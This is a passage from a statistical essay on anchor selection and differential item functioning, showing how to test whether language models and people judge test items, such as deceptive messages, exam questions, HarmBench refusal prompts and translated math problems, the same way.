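| Method | False alarms, 250 per group | 750 | 1,500 | Hits, 250 per group | 750 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All other items | 20% | 48% | 78% | 27% | 64% | 90% |
| Purification | 17% | 25% | 31% | 29% | 77% | 95% |
| Four anchors, ranked by all-other tests | 13% | 33% | 45% | 20% | 60% | 93% |
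| Four anchors, ranked by significant single-anchor tests | 15% | 32% | 5% | 19% | 59% | 100% |
| Iterative forward, ranked by significant single-anchor tests | 18% | 22% | 6% | 30% | 83% | 100% |

*Simulated 40-item test with 18 DIF items, all favoring the focal group (Kopf and colleagues, 2013)*

A short calculation explains the first row. Each of the 22 clean items is compared with 39 others, of which 18 have a DIF effect of 0.5. The average effect across the 39 is 18 × 0.5/39, or 0.23, so a clean item appears to have a DIF effect of −0.23. A true DIF item has 17 other DIF items among its 39 comparisons and appears to have an effect of 0.28. Because both apparent effects are about equally far from zero, the all-other method flags nearly all items of both kinds when there are enough respondents. Ranking items by the same tests hardly separates the two kinds either. With 1,500 respondents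 per group, 70% of the four-item anchors chosen this way still contained at least one DIF item.

Comparing items one at a time worked better because the clean items agreed with one another and were in a narrow majority, so a clean item differed from 18 others and a DIF item from 22. This small advantage appears only when there are enough respondents for most real differences to be significant, which is why the false alarm rates in the last two rows rise before they fall. With 750 respondents per group, there was enough data to detect the errors that bad anchors caused, but not enough to avoid choosing those anchors.

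The smallest samples are the most relevant here because studies of language models rarely include hundreds of independent systems. At 250 respondents per group, even the recommended method flagged on average about five of the 18 DIF items and four of the 22 clean ones. A researcher who took each flag as evidence of a difference between the human concept and the models' would have been wrong about almost half of the flags.

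The 2015 study repeated the exercise with a larger difference in mean level, 1 instead of 0.5, and slightly smaller DIF effects of 0.4. It compared 17 methods on tests in which up to 40% of the items had DIF. The threshold strategies did best when the DIF was unbalanced. With 40% of the items affected, the older strategies for choosing four anchors produced far too many false alarms. For some of them the rate rose with the sample size, while the threshold strategies' rates fell. The p-value version was best for choosing four anchors, and the version based on Wald statistics was best for the longer anchors of the forward class. Kopf and colleagues also included an ideal ranking that put all the DIF-free items first. In small and medium samples with unbalanced DIF, it still did better than any strategy based on the data.

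### How long the anchor should be

A longer anchor reduces random error. Suppose the difference between the groups in one item's estimated difficulty has standard error s. An anchor of m items adds the sampling error of its own average. If the errors are roughly independent, the standard error of the tested difference becomes

s√(1 + 1/m).

This comes to 1.41s with one anchor, 1.12s with four and 1.01s with 39, so four anchors give most of the possible gain in precision. In the 2013 simulation, s is about 0.2 with 250 respondents per group. By the formula, tests with one, four and 39 anchors should then detect a DIF effect of 0.5 about 42%, 61% and 69% of the time. With balanced DIF, the observed hit rates were 35%, 58% and 68%.

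A longer anchor is also more likely to include an item with DIF, but in the simulations the share of DIF items in the anchor mattered more than whether it contained any. In the hardest condition with 1,500 respondents per group, at least a quarter of the anchors from the recommended forward procedure contained a DIF item, yet the tests flagged only 6% of the clean items. One or two DIF items among twenty shift the average only slightly, while a one-item anchor with DIF shifts the scale by the item's full DIF effect. When the one-item anchors had DIF, the tests flagged 54% to 70% of the clean items at that sample size, depending on the ranking strategy.

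Kopf and colleagues found false alarm rates above 5% even when every anchor was clean. In follow-up simulations, the clean anchors that the strategies had chosen were systematically shifted toward the DIF items, unlike clean anchors drawn at random. The ranking can cause this shift. An item without DIF may, by chance, have an estimated effect of 0.2, part of the way toward the DIF items at 0.5. It then rises to the top of the ranking because it differs significantly from few items of either kind, and using it as an anchor carries its chance error into the common scale.

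Extra anchors average out such errors, and software can also skip the first candidates. In the R software for these methods, documented in Debian's *anchor.Rd*, the constant class uses four anchors by default. The forward class skips the first 10% of candidates and stops adding anchors when their number reaches 80% of the number of items without significant differential item functioning (DIF).

### When the contaminated items agree

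None of the simulated tests had DIF in more than 45% of its items. We can use the five messages to see what happens when more than half the items have DIF. The plain lie and the forged quotation misstate facts about the world, while the false promise, the white lie and the flattery misrepresent the sender's intentions or feelings. Suppose the models judge the first two exactly as people do but judge the other three more harshly, with DIF effects of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

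A researcher who does not know this compares each message with the average of the other four. For the plain lie, the other four average (0 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.525, so its DIF effect appears to be 0 − 0.525 = −0.525. For the false promise, the other four average (0 + 0 + 0.7 + 0.8)/4 = 0.375, so its DIF effect appears to be 0.6 − 0.375 = 0.225.

| Message | True DIF effect | Mean of the other four | Deviation from that mean | DIF effect with the false promise as anchor |
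|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lie | 0 | 0.525 | −0.525 | −0.6 |
| Forged quotation | 0 | 0.525 | −0.525 | −0.6 |
| False promise | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.225 | 0 |
| White lie | 0.7 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.1 |
| Flattery | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.2 |

*Ranking five messages when three of them have DIF in the same direction (logits)*

The false promise deviates least and becomes the anchor, while the two clean messages rank last. As in the earlier example with the flattery as anchor, the models' mean level comes out too high, this time by 0.6, and the clean messages appear to have DIF. Anchor-all-test-all leads to the same anchor. If the first step sets the average effect to zero, the messages deviate by −0.42, −0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.38, and the false promise, at 0.18, is again the closest to zero.

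With more respondents, this mistake happens more consistently. If each deviation has a standard error of 0.2, as it might with a few hundred respondents per group, the Wald statistics are about −2.6, −2.6, 1.1, 1.8 and 2.4, and chance may still rank a clean message first. With sixteen times as many respondents, the standard error falls to 0.05 and the statistics become −10.5, −10.5, 4.5, 7 and 9.5. Their order is the same, but noise is now much less likely to change it. A larger sample doesn't remove the deviations, because they come from the true effects and the choice of comparison.

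The strategies that compare messages one at a time also fail. With a few hundred respondents per group, each clean message differs significantly from the three contaminated ones, but each contaminated message differs significantly only from the two clean ones. The contaminated messages therefore have fewer significant results and rank first. Counting significant results would favor the clean pair only if the sample were large enough to distinguish 0.6 from 0.7, which would take around 20,000 people and as many models. If the three effects were all exactly 0.7, no sample would be large enough. The threshold strategy based on Wald statistics ranks the contaminated messages first at any sample size, because its threshold grows with the statistics.

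Purification can still choose the wrong anchor, even though it repeatedly checks its own result. In the smaller sample, the first round flags the plain lie, the forged quotation and the flattery. This leaves the false promise and the white lie as the anchor, with an average effect of 0.65. The flattery differs from that average by only 0.15, so the second round clears it and returns it to the anchor. The third round again flags only the plain lie and the forged quotation. Another round would give the same result, so the procedure stops, and the final anchor is exactly the three messages that have DIF.

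Wallin and Huang describe all such procedures with one formula,

next anchor set = S(T₁(A), …, T_J(A)),

where A is the current anchor set, T₁(A) to T_J(A) are the test statistics of the J items computed with it, and S is the selection rule. The current anchors determine the scale, the scale determines the test results, and the results determine the next anchors. The procedure stops when a set selects itself again. The three contaminated messages do this, but so would the two clean ones. With the plain lie and the forged quotation as anchors, the other three messages deviate by 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the analyst flags them all in every round. Both sets are stable, and the starting point determines which one the procedure reaches. Starting from all the items favors the larger group. As *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out, purification implicitly assumes that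 a reasonably large set of items is free of DIF.

How plausible that assumption is depends on how the items were created. Strobl, Kopf and colleagues (2021) observe in *Anchor Point Selection* that it can seem natural for an exam, because content experts have put so much work into the questions. They also note that assuming most items have no DIF amounts to assuming that most measure the intended trait and nothing else on which the groups differ. In the example, three of the five messages also measure how seriously a respondent takes misrepresented feelings, and the models differ from people on that. A researcher who writes mostly borderline cases to probe a concept may easily create a majority of items with DIF.

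## Setting a common scale without naming anchors

Some methods need no anchor items. The answers determine the DIF effects up to a common shift c, so the analyst needs only a rule for choosing c. Each method bases its rule on an assumption about the overall pattern of DIF effects. This assumption replaces the anchor items and, like a choice of anchors, can be wrong without worsening the model's fit.

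### The median and the mean

The minimum-L1 rule chooses the shift that makes the absolute DIF effects smallest in total. Under the Rasch model, the analyst minimizes

|δ₁ − c| + |δ₂ − c| + … + |δ_J − c|,

where δ₁ to δ_J are the DIF effects of the J items. Any median of the effects gives the minimum. Wallin and Huang apply the rule to the effects from the flattery example, 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, whose median is 0. With c = 0 the total is 1.4. Raising c to 0.1 adds 0.1 to three of the distances and takes 0.1 from two, so the total rises to 1.5. Lowering c to −0.1 adds 0.1 to all five, for a total of 1.9. The rule therefore keeps c at 0, which is the true scale.

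A researcher doesn't know the true effects but can start from any anchor, even a bad one. With the flattery as anchor, the estimated effects were −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. Their median is −0.8, and subtracting it from each gives 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 again.

An older rule requires the DIF effects to sum to zero, which assumes that effects in opposite directions cancel. The shift is then the mean of the five effects, 1.4/5 = 0.28. The three clean messages appear to have effects of −0.28, the white lie 0.32 and the flattery 0.52, and the models appear 0.28 logits stricter than they are. The sum-to-zero rule does better than the median when the effects do cancel. If one message had an effect of −0.8 and the other four had 0.2 each, the mean would be 0, which is correct, but the median would be 0.2.

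If most items are shifted by the same amount, the median rule treats those items as invariant and flags the truly invariant items as having DIF in the opposite direction.

When discriminations vary, a shift of c changes an item's effect by its discrimination times c, so items with high discriminations get more weight. In *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, Chen and colleagues work out how many items must be free of DIF to guarantee the right answer. If all discriminations are equal, more than half must be. If the largest discrimination is twice the smallest, more than two-thirds must be, because in the worst case every item with DIF has twice the weight of every item without it. These thresholds hold for any pattern of DIF, but with equal discriminations a single DIF-free item can be enough if half the other items have positive effects and half have negative ones,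 because the median is then still 0.

### Testing for DIF without a known anchor

Chen and colleagues use the minimum-L1 rule to estimate and test DIF effects. They fit the model with an arbitrary item as a temporary anchor, then compute the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. To measure uncertainty, they draw thousands of sets of parameters from the estimated sampling distribution and recompute the shift for each. The spread of the resulting DIF effects gives a confidence interval and a p-value for every item, including the temporary anchor.

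They tested this on simulated questionnaires of 25 items, of which 5, 10 or 14 had DIF, with 500 or 1,000 respondents split equally between two groups. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. They set a limit of 5% on the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged items that have no DIF. The observed rate was between 1.7% and 4.4% in all 24 settings.

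The minimum-L1 method also separated DIF items from clean ones well. With 500 respondents and DIF effects of 0.6 to 0.7, it ranked a DIF item above a clean item 91% to 94% of the time. Tests that used five truly clean anchors did so 88% to 92% of the time, and tests with one clean anchor 80% to 87%. The method can do better than tests with known anchors because it uses all the items to set the scale.

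However, the minimum-L1 assumption was true in every simulated setting. Even when 14 of the 25 items had DIF, eight of the effects were positive and six negative, so they largely balanced. The simulations show that the inference works when the assumption holds, but they did not test cases where most items shift in one direction.

Chen and colleagues also analyzed the answers of 823 women and 609 men in the United Kingdom to the revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire. They flagged 11 of the 23 extraversion items. At the same level of extraversion, women were more likely to say they had many friends, and men were more likely to say they nearly always had a "ready answer" when people talked to them. Flagging almost half the items leaves little room for error in the assumption that most items are clean, although the effects ran in both directions.

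### A few large differences

The rule of Strobl and colleagues looks for a shift at which a few items have nearly all the DIF. They borrow the Gini index, which economists use to measure how unequally a country's income is distributed. Let dⱼ = |δⱼ − c| be the size of item j's DIF effect after the shift, and rⱼ its rank, with the smallest ranked 1. The index is

G(c) = 2(r₁d₁ + … + r_J d_J) / (J(d₁ + … + d_J)) − (J + 1)/J,

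and the analyst chooses the c that makes it largest. If one item in ten has DIF and the others have none, G is 0.9, whether the item's effect is 0.75 or 1.5.

Alignment, which Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén introduced in 2014 for comparing many groups at once, relies on a similar assumption. In the two-group Rasch case, the analyst minimizes the sum of the square roots of the distances. Square roots grow slowly, so one large effect adds less to the sum than several medium ones with the same total.

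| Shift c | Sum of distances | Sum of squares | Sum of square roots | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.63 |
| 0.28 | 1.68 | 0.61 | 2.87 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 2.77 | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 2.60 | 1.96 | 3.13 | 0.34 |

*Four criteria for the effects 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. The first three should be small and the Gini index large.*

Three of the criteria give the true scale. The sum of squares is smallest at the mean, so minimizing it is the same as making the effects sum to zero.

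Like the median rule, the Gini index and alignment can treat the wrong items as invariant if most items have DIF. Asparouhov and Muthén, whom Strobl and colleagues quote, acknowledge that if most items have the same DIF effect, alignment will choose "the noninvariant indicators as the invariant ones". In simulations where 60% of the items had the same DIF effect, most of the methods Strobl and colleagues compared treated the larger cluster as invariant. They argue that without outside information either cluster could be the invariant one, and recommend plotting the criterion over the whole range of shifts instead of reporting only the best shift.

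Such a plot can reveal the true scale even when the rule misses it. In the earlier example where three of the five messages had effects of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the Gini index has its highest peak, 0.50, at c = 0.7, but it also has a peak of 0.44 at c = 0, the true scale. A researcher who saw both peaks could examine the messages and consider which group was more likely to get the same judgments from people and models.

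The Gini index and alignment criteria also reduce precision. In the Rasch case, the best shift under either criterion always sets one item's DIF effect to exactly zero, so the scale depends on a single item and its sampling error. This may be one reason conventional anchor selection did better than both in simulations with balanced DIF.

### Penalties and priors

Regularized estimation finds the DIF items while fitting the model. The analyst minimizes

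−ℓ + λ(|δ₁| + … + |δ_J|),

where ℓ is the logarithm of the likelihood and λ, the tuning parameter, is a positive number. The first term rewards a good fit, and the second, known as a lasso penalty, charges for every DIF effect. An item's effect moves away from zero only if doing so improves ℓ by more than λ per logit. The items left at exactly zero serve as anchors. The method assumes sparsity, meaning that most DIF effects are zero.

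If λ is very large, all the effects are zero, and the whole difference between people and models appears as a difference in their levels. As λ decreases, more items can have DIF. As λ approaches zero, the estimates depend almost entirely on fit. The penalty then matters only for selecting among descriptions that fit equally well, which gives the same answer as the minimum-L1 rule. At exactly zero there is no penalty, so the shift is undetermined.

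Analysts usually try a series of values for λ. Wallin and colleagues choose among them with the Bayesian information criterion. The penalty pulls even real effects toward zero, so before comparing the values they refit the model for each one without the penalty, keeping at zero the effects that the penalty had set to zero.

The choice of λ can matter a lot. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the lasso ranked items about as well as the minimum-L1 method in some settings with large effects. With 500 respondents and the smaller effects, it ranked a DIF item above a clean one only 67% to 81% of the time. On the extraversion questionnaire, it flagged seven items, six of which were among the 11 that the minimum-L1 method flagged. The penalty above covers only intercepts, so it can miss DIF in the discriminations.

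Approximate invariance allows every item to have some DIF. In this Bayesian approach, the analyst gives each DIF effect a prior distribution, which describes what is plausible before seeing the answers. The prior is usually normal, with mean zero and a small variance, so the analyst assumes that many items may differ, but only slightly and around an average of zero. With a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the analyst expects about 95% of the effects to lie within 0.2 logits of zero.

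This can suit a concept that models have learned to use almost as people do. It suits the five messages less well because a normal prior penalizes squared effects. If the analyst has no strong prior view of the models' level, this penalty favors the mean shift of 0.28 over the true shift of 0. Wallin and Huang recommend checking how the results change with the prior variance, especially when the answers contain little information about the common scale.

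### DIF items as outliers

Using each message in turn as the only anchor gives five estimates of the models' mean level, 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Halpin (2022), in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling*, treats such estimates as data points and the DIF items as outliers among them. The calculation starts from a robust estimate such as the median and gives each item the weight

(1 − (u/k)²)² if |u| ≤ k, and 0 otherwise,

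where u is the distance between the item's estimate and the current overall estimate. The analyst then takes the weighted average, recomputes the weights, and repeats until the result settles. The cutoff k is about 1.96 times the standard error of the item's estimate, so that dropping an item amounts to flagging it for DIF at the 5% level.

If the standard error is 0.2 for every message, k is 0.39. The white lie and the flattery then have weight 0, and the estimated level is 0. A message whose estimate was off by 0.2 would have a weight of about 0.55.

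Halpin's follow-up paper, *Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (2024), proves that with enough respondents the estimate approaches the most common value among the items. Two clean items are enough if every DIF item has a different effect, but if all the DIF items have the same effect, they must make up less than half the test. At exactly half, Halpin points out, either half of the items could be described as the clean one, and counting items can't show which description is right.

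In theory, robust scaling can succeed where the median rule fails. With effects of 0, 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the median is 0.6 but the most common value is 0. In practice, the standard errors would have to be much smaller than 0.1 to show that the last three effects differ from one another. The calculation could also start at the median and stay there. The published version of Halpin's first paper (2024) suggests plotting the function being minimized to find any competing solutions, but doesn't make clear what to do when two are about equally good.

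The follow-up paper also offers a way to check whether DIF affects the comparison of levels. The analyst computes the difference between groups twice, once as a plain average over all the items and once with the robust weights. For the original five messages, the plain average is 0.28 and the robust one is 0. Halpin provides a test of whether the gap between the two estimates is larger than chance would produce. A researcher who only wants to know whether models are stricter than people can use this check to see how much the answer depends on DIF, without testing each item.

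### Why intervals after selection are too narrow

Many analysts use the data to decide which items are clean, then compute confidence intervals as if they had known this in advance. The intervals allow for random error in the answers but not for the chance that another sample would have led to different anchors.

Suppose a procedure is equally likely to choose a clean anchor or one with a DIF effect of 0.4, and that the models' true level is 0. With either anchor, the estimated level has a standard error of 0.1, so the researcher reports a 95% interval of about 0.2 on either side of the estimate. But across samples, half of the estimates cluster around 0 and half around 0.4, so their overall standard deviation is 0.22. The reported interval contains the true level only about half the time.

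Refitting a lasso model without its penalty removes the bias toward zero, but it doesn't account for having used the same answers to choose which effects are zero. Chen and colleagues' method avoids this problem by recomputing the shift in every simulated draw, so each interval includes the uncertainty about the scale. They also suggest collecting new data to confirm important DIF effects. New data would show whether a difference recurs, but if the assumption behind the scale is wrong, the new estimates will contain the same error.

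### Do people and machines differ on only a few items?

Sparsity is easiest to defend when there is a reason to expect most items to be free of DIF. Wallin and colleagues give the example of educational tests with a small number of DIF items. If a few questions have leaked, for instance, only those should work differently for the candidates who saw them.

The same assumption is arguably reasonable for people and language models. Models learn how to use words from human writing, so they may well treat most ordinary cases as people do and differ only on unusual ones. Differences may also come from quirks of single items, such as an ambiguous phrase or an odd prompt. If these quirks push some answers up and others down, the median rule can work even when many items have DIF.

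At least one AI tool, the R package aiDIF from causalfragility-lab, already relies on a similar assumption. It applies Halpin's method to the scoring of essays and short answers, testing whether replacing human scorers with an AI system changes item difficulties more for one group of test takers than for another. To link the scales of human and AI scoring, it can rely on the assumption that most items are free of such effects. This is easier to believe than the corresponding claim about concepts, because people answer the items in both cases.

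The case against setting a common scale without naming anchors starts from cross-cultural research. Halpin developed robust scaling for measures of human development used in different cultures, where researchers cannot assume that only a small proportion of items have differential item functioning. Models differ from people in more ways than two human cultures differ from each other, so the assumption seems at least as doubtful for them. If models read the word "deceptive" differently from people, the results for every message could also shift at once. Because models resemble one another, testing more of them may only repeat the shift.

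Sparsity is therefore more plausible for item-specific quirks than for a difference in the concept itself, which the researcher most wants to detect. With several families of models, the median rule works only if each family has a suitable pattern of effects, but the clean items can differ between families.

Comparing several rules is a useful check. If the models look stricter than people under the sum-to-zero rule but not under the median rule, the conclusion depends on an assumption that the researcher has to defend. Agreement between the rules is weaker evidence, because a shift common to all the items would look like a difference in strictness under every rule.

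## Testing items one by one, and results for AI systems

Once a scale is set, a researcher can test each item for DIF. Some tests match people and AI models on an observed score, such as the number of messages each called deceptive. Others compare item parameters in a fitted statistical model. Both kinds rely on anchors, but a researcher who matches on a score may choose them without noticing. In several of the first studies to apply these tests to AI systems, the findings depend on what the researchers held equal.

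### The Mantel-Haenszel test

Mantel and Haenszel introduced their test in biostatistics in 1959, and psychometricians later adopted it for DIF. The analyst sorts respondents by a matching score, an observed score that stands in for their level. For each value of the score, the analyst makes a table that shows how many people in each group answered yes or no to one item (*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, 2026).

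Suppose a researcher tests the forged quotation on 100 people and 100 models and, for simplicity, uses only two score groups.

| | People: yes | People: no | Models: yes | Models: no | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 2.25 |
| High scorers | 45 | 5 | 40 | 10 | 2.25 |

*Invented answers to one item, with respondents matched on their scores*

Among low scorers, the odds of a yes are 30/20 = 1.5 for people and 20/30 = 0.67 for models, a ratio of 2.25. Among high scorers, the odds are 9 and 4, which again gives 2.25. To combine the tables into a common odds ratio, the analyst multiplies people's yes answers by models' no answers in each table, divides by the number of respondents in the table, and adds up the results. The analyst then does the same with people's no answers and models' yes answers, and divides the first sum by the second:

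(30 × 30/100 + 45 × 10/100) / (20 × 20/100 + 5 × 40/100) = 13.5/6 = 2.25.

The significance test compares the number of people in one group who said yes with the number expected if group membership made no difference. Half of all low scorers and 85% of all high scorers said yes, so the expected number is 25 + 42.5 = 67.5, against 75 observed. Reducing the difference by a small correction, squaring it and dividing by the variance gives a test statistic of 5.1, which is above the 3.84 threshold for significance at the 5% level.

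With enough respondents, even trivial DIF is statistically significant, so analysts also classify its size. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organization, multiplies the natural logarithm of the common odds ratio by −2.35 to get a value called delta. Ignoring the sign, ETS calls DIF negligible below 1, moderate from 1 and large from 1.5, which correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. The forged quotation has a delta of −2.35 × 0.81, or about −1.9, so its DIF is large. The minus sign means that models say yes less readily than people with the same score. At a score where half of the people say yes, only 31% of models do.

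ETS also classifies DIF as large only if it is significantly greater than 1 on the delta scale, and this estimate is too uncertain to meet that requirement. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.2 to 4.3, which is 0.4 to 3.5 in delta.

### The matching score as a hidden anchor

Although nobody named an anchor in this example, the test treats a person and a model with the same score as equally strict. This is correct only if the items that make up the score work the same way in both groups. Wallin and Huang conclude that the matching score serves as the anchor.

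Testing items one by one can go wrong in the earlier example, where models judged only the white lie and the flattery more harshly, with DIF effects of 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose the researcher tests the false promise, which has no DIF, and matches respondents on how many of the five messages they called deceptive. Under the Rasch model, the probability that a matched respondent called the false promise deceptive depends only on the item difficulties and that total, so the researcher can calculate it exactly.

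| Messages called deceptive | People | Models | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 1.14 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.70 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 2.00 |

*Probability that the false promise is one of the messages a respondent called deceptive*

Models say yes to the white lie and the flattery more easily, so a model can reach the same total as a person while being less strict. The false promise then seems to have DIF against the models, although both groups judge it the same way. The real DIF also looks smaller than it is. Among respondents with a total of three, the white lie's effect appears to be 0.47 instead of 0.6. If the researcher counted only the plain lie, the forged quotation and the false promise, the odds of a yes to the false promise would be equal in both groups at every score.

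Many analysts match on the rest score, which leaves out the item under test. This removes that item's own DIF from the score but not the DIF of the other items. Wallin and Huang point out that under the Rasch model the total score contains all the information in the answers about a respondent's level, so if no item has DIF, matching on it works even when one group is stricter on average. The rest score lacks this property, so people and models with the same rest score can still differ in average strictness, and the test may flag an item that has no DIF. Matching on the total score under the two-parameter model has the same problem, as does matching on wide score bands. Purification can improve a matching score by dropping flagged items, but this is a way of selecting anchors.

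### Regression, likelihood-ratio and Lord's tests

Mantel-Haenszel averages over the score groups, so it can miss non-uniform DIF. When the two groups' curves cross, as in the earlier white lie example, the odds ratios lie on both sides of 1 and may cancel out. Logistic regression avoids this by letting the difference vary with the score:

logit Pr(yes) = β₀ + β₁S + β₂G + β₃(S × G),

where S is the matching score and G is 0 for people and 1 for models. The analyst first fits the equation with the score alone, then adds the group, then adds the product of the two. If adding the group improves the fit significantly, the item has uniform DIF, and if adding the product does, the DIF is non-uniform. In the table for the forged quotation, β₂ is −0.81 and β₃ is zero. When β₃ is not zero, β₂ describes only respondents with a score of 0, so analysts usually report the difference at a typical score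 instead.

The likelihood-ratio test uses levels from an item response model instead of scores. The analyst fits the model twice, both times holding the anchors' parameters equal across groups. The tested item's parameters are also held equal in the first fit but may differ between groups in the second. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from the first fit to the second. To be significant at the 5% level, it must exceed 3.84 if one parameter may differ and 5.99 if two may. The anchors are explicit here, but a contaminated anchor distorts the test just as a contaminated score does, as *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* notes.

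Frederic Lord's chi-square needs only a separate fit in each group. After putting the two sets of parameters on a common scale, the analyst tests the differences in difficulty and discrimination together. If the errors in these two estimated differences were uncorrelated, the statistic would be the sum of their squared Wald statistics. A difference of 0.6 in difficulty and one of 0.2 in discrimination, each with a standard error of 0.2, would give 9 + 1 = 10, well above the cutoff of 5.99. In practice the errors are correlated, and the full formula accounts for this.

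### Students and chatbots

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, compares people with AI systems directly. It uses two tests. The first is a chemistry test with 22 multiple-choice questions, taken by 931 high school students. The second is the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam, taken by more than 4,800 people. Six chatbots, an older and a newer one from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, took each test 20 times, and the researchers pooled the 120 sets of answers for each test. The level here is ability, and a yes is a correct answer.

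Zeinfeld and colleagues matched on the rest score, so all the other questions served as the implicit anchor for each question. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry questions and 29 of the 40 exam questions. Logistic regression, for which they also required a minimum improvement in fit, flagged ten on each test. Mantel-Haenszel also flagged those 20, but the published lists give the opposite direction for each. The Mantel-Haenszel direction labels were probably mixed up, because the raw scores agree with the regression. On chemistry question 16, for example, the chatbots were right 92% of the time and the students 43%. The regression lists this as a chatbot advantage, and Mantel-Haenszel as a disadvantage. Zeinfeld and colleagues regard Mantel-Haenszel as the noisier method, but noise is unlikely to have reversed all 20 directions.

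The researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of students and repeated the analysis 50 times per test to see how often chance alone produces a flag. Mantel-Haenszel produced scattered false alarms on both tests. The regression produced none on the entrance exam, but on the chemistry test it flagged three questions in more than 10% of the runs. Answers to those three hardly correlated with the rest of the test. Zeinfeld and colleagues therefore recommend the regression, but only for questions that correlate at least 0.2 with the score on the rest of the test.

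This negative control is a good check on sampling noise, but it can't reveal a contaminated matching score, because two random samples of students have the same ability on average and every question works the same way in both. With chatbots, the regression flagged ten of the 22 chemistry questions, and each of those ten counted toward the matching score used to test the other questions.

A different anchor could reverse some of the findings. By a rough estimate from the raw percentages, question 16 is 2.7 logits easier for chatbots than for students, while question 15 is 1.8 logits harder. The 4.5-logit gap between them remains whichever anchor is used. Question 4 is only 0.4 logits easier for chatbots, but it would seem 2.3 logits harder for them if question 16 were the anchor, and 2.3 logits easier if question 15 were.

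Two chemistry experts who studied the flagged questions found that chatbots did relatively well where formal rules lead to the answer, as in assigning oxidation states, and relatively poorly on diagrams, subtle wording and long calculations. Because this finding compares kinds of question, it should hold with different anchors. However, the experts knew beforehand whether chatbots had done relatively well or poorly on each flagged question, and they did not examine the unflagged questions for comparison.

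The newer chatbots may also have seen some questions in training. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) treats such exposure as one way that anchors can fail to work the same in all models. Comparing exposed with unexposed models is difficult because newer models are usually both more exposed and more capable. The study instead gives each model the original question and a paraphrase. A model that has memorized the question does better on the original, while one that has the skill should do equally well on both. The paraphrase serves as the anchor, which assumes that rewording the question did not change its difficulty.

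### Refusals by models from different developers

The same tests can compare groups of models. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) used published results for 81 models to examine HarmBench, a benchmark of prompts meant to get a model to do something harmful. A model passed a prompt only if two AI judges both gave its response the top safety score.

The researchers estimated each model's level of refusal from all 398 usable prompts, sorted the models into three bands by level, and compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models within each band. To allow for testing so many prompts, they simulated 5,000 data sets without DIF and flagged a prompt only if its statistic exceeded the largest statistic in 95% of those sets. The Mantel-Haenszel test flagged 13 prompts. When they estimated levels separately for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer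 scenario, and requests for copyrighted text, only one flag remained. Logistic regression gave similar results, with 17 flags at first and two when levels were estimated separately.

A hypothetical example shows how a combined score can produce such flags. Suppose a benchmark has 300 ordinary harmful requests and 100 copyright requests. One model refuses 80% of the ordinary requests and 20% of the copyright ones, and another refuses 60% and 80%. Both refuse 260 out of 400, so the test treats them as equally inclined to refuse, even though they differ by 20 percentage points on ordinary requests and by 60 on copyright. If the first pattern is typical of one developer's models and the second of another's, many prompts will show DIF. Stewart and colleagues think the copyright prompts behave differently from the others because a model's response to them depends mostly on which texts it has memorized.

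The developers' models may still respond differently, even though the number of flags drops from 13 to one. If one developer's models refused all copyright requests more readily, matching within copyright would treat this as a difference in overall level, and no single prompt would stand out. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that separate levels can hide real differences between developers in this way. Matching within a category suits a researcher looking for odd prompts, but the combined score is better for checking whether two models with the same overall score refuse the same things.

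Closed models passed 78% of the prompts on average and open models passed 51%, but comparing the two groups produced no flags under any matching. The analysis counts this whole gap as a difference in level. The result would look the same if closed models understood "harmful" more broadly and this affected all prompts about equally.

### The same items in different languages

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares languages instead of groups of respondents. The researchers tested 102 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters, on the 250 math problems of the MGSM benchmark in English and ten other languages, and fitted a Rasch model for each language. They used anchors rather than assume that ability was equal across languages because, although the same models answered every version, models are often weaker in some languages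 than in others.

The researchers ranked the problems by difficulty within each language and chose as anchors the 63 whose ranks varied least across languages. They used these anchors to align each language with English, then tested the other 187 problems and flagged 48.3% of them on average. The share ranged from 34% to 63% and was highest for Swahili and Telugu. The tested problems differed in difficulty from their English versions by 1.14 logits on average, ignoring direction. On a second benchmark, the multiple-choice test Global MMLU, they flagged 31.8%.

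The 48.3% is the share of tested MGSM problems that change in translation, and the 63 most stable problems were never tested. If none of those change, the share for all MGSM problems is about 36%. But some may change, because a problem can keep its rank while its difficulty shifts. For example, the hardest problem can become much harder and still rank last. Choosing problems by stable rank may therefore favor very easy and very hard ones, whose difficulties are the least certain.

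A different anchor set would move all the differences for a language by the same amount. If most of the differences in Swahili were in one direction, another set could clear many of the flagged problems and flag some of the anchors instead. If they were in both directions, many flags would remain under any anchor set. The published averages ignore direction, so they do not show which is true. Conclusions about subject matter also depend on the measure. On Global MMLU, difficulty ranks agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, but science and technology questions were flagged most often (45.1%) and humanities questions least often (23.5%).

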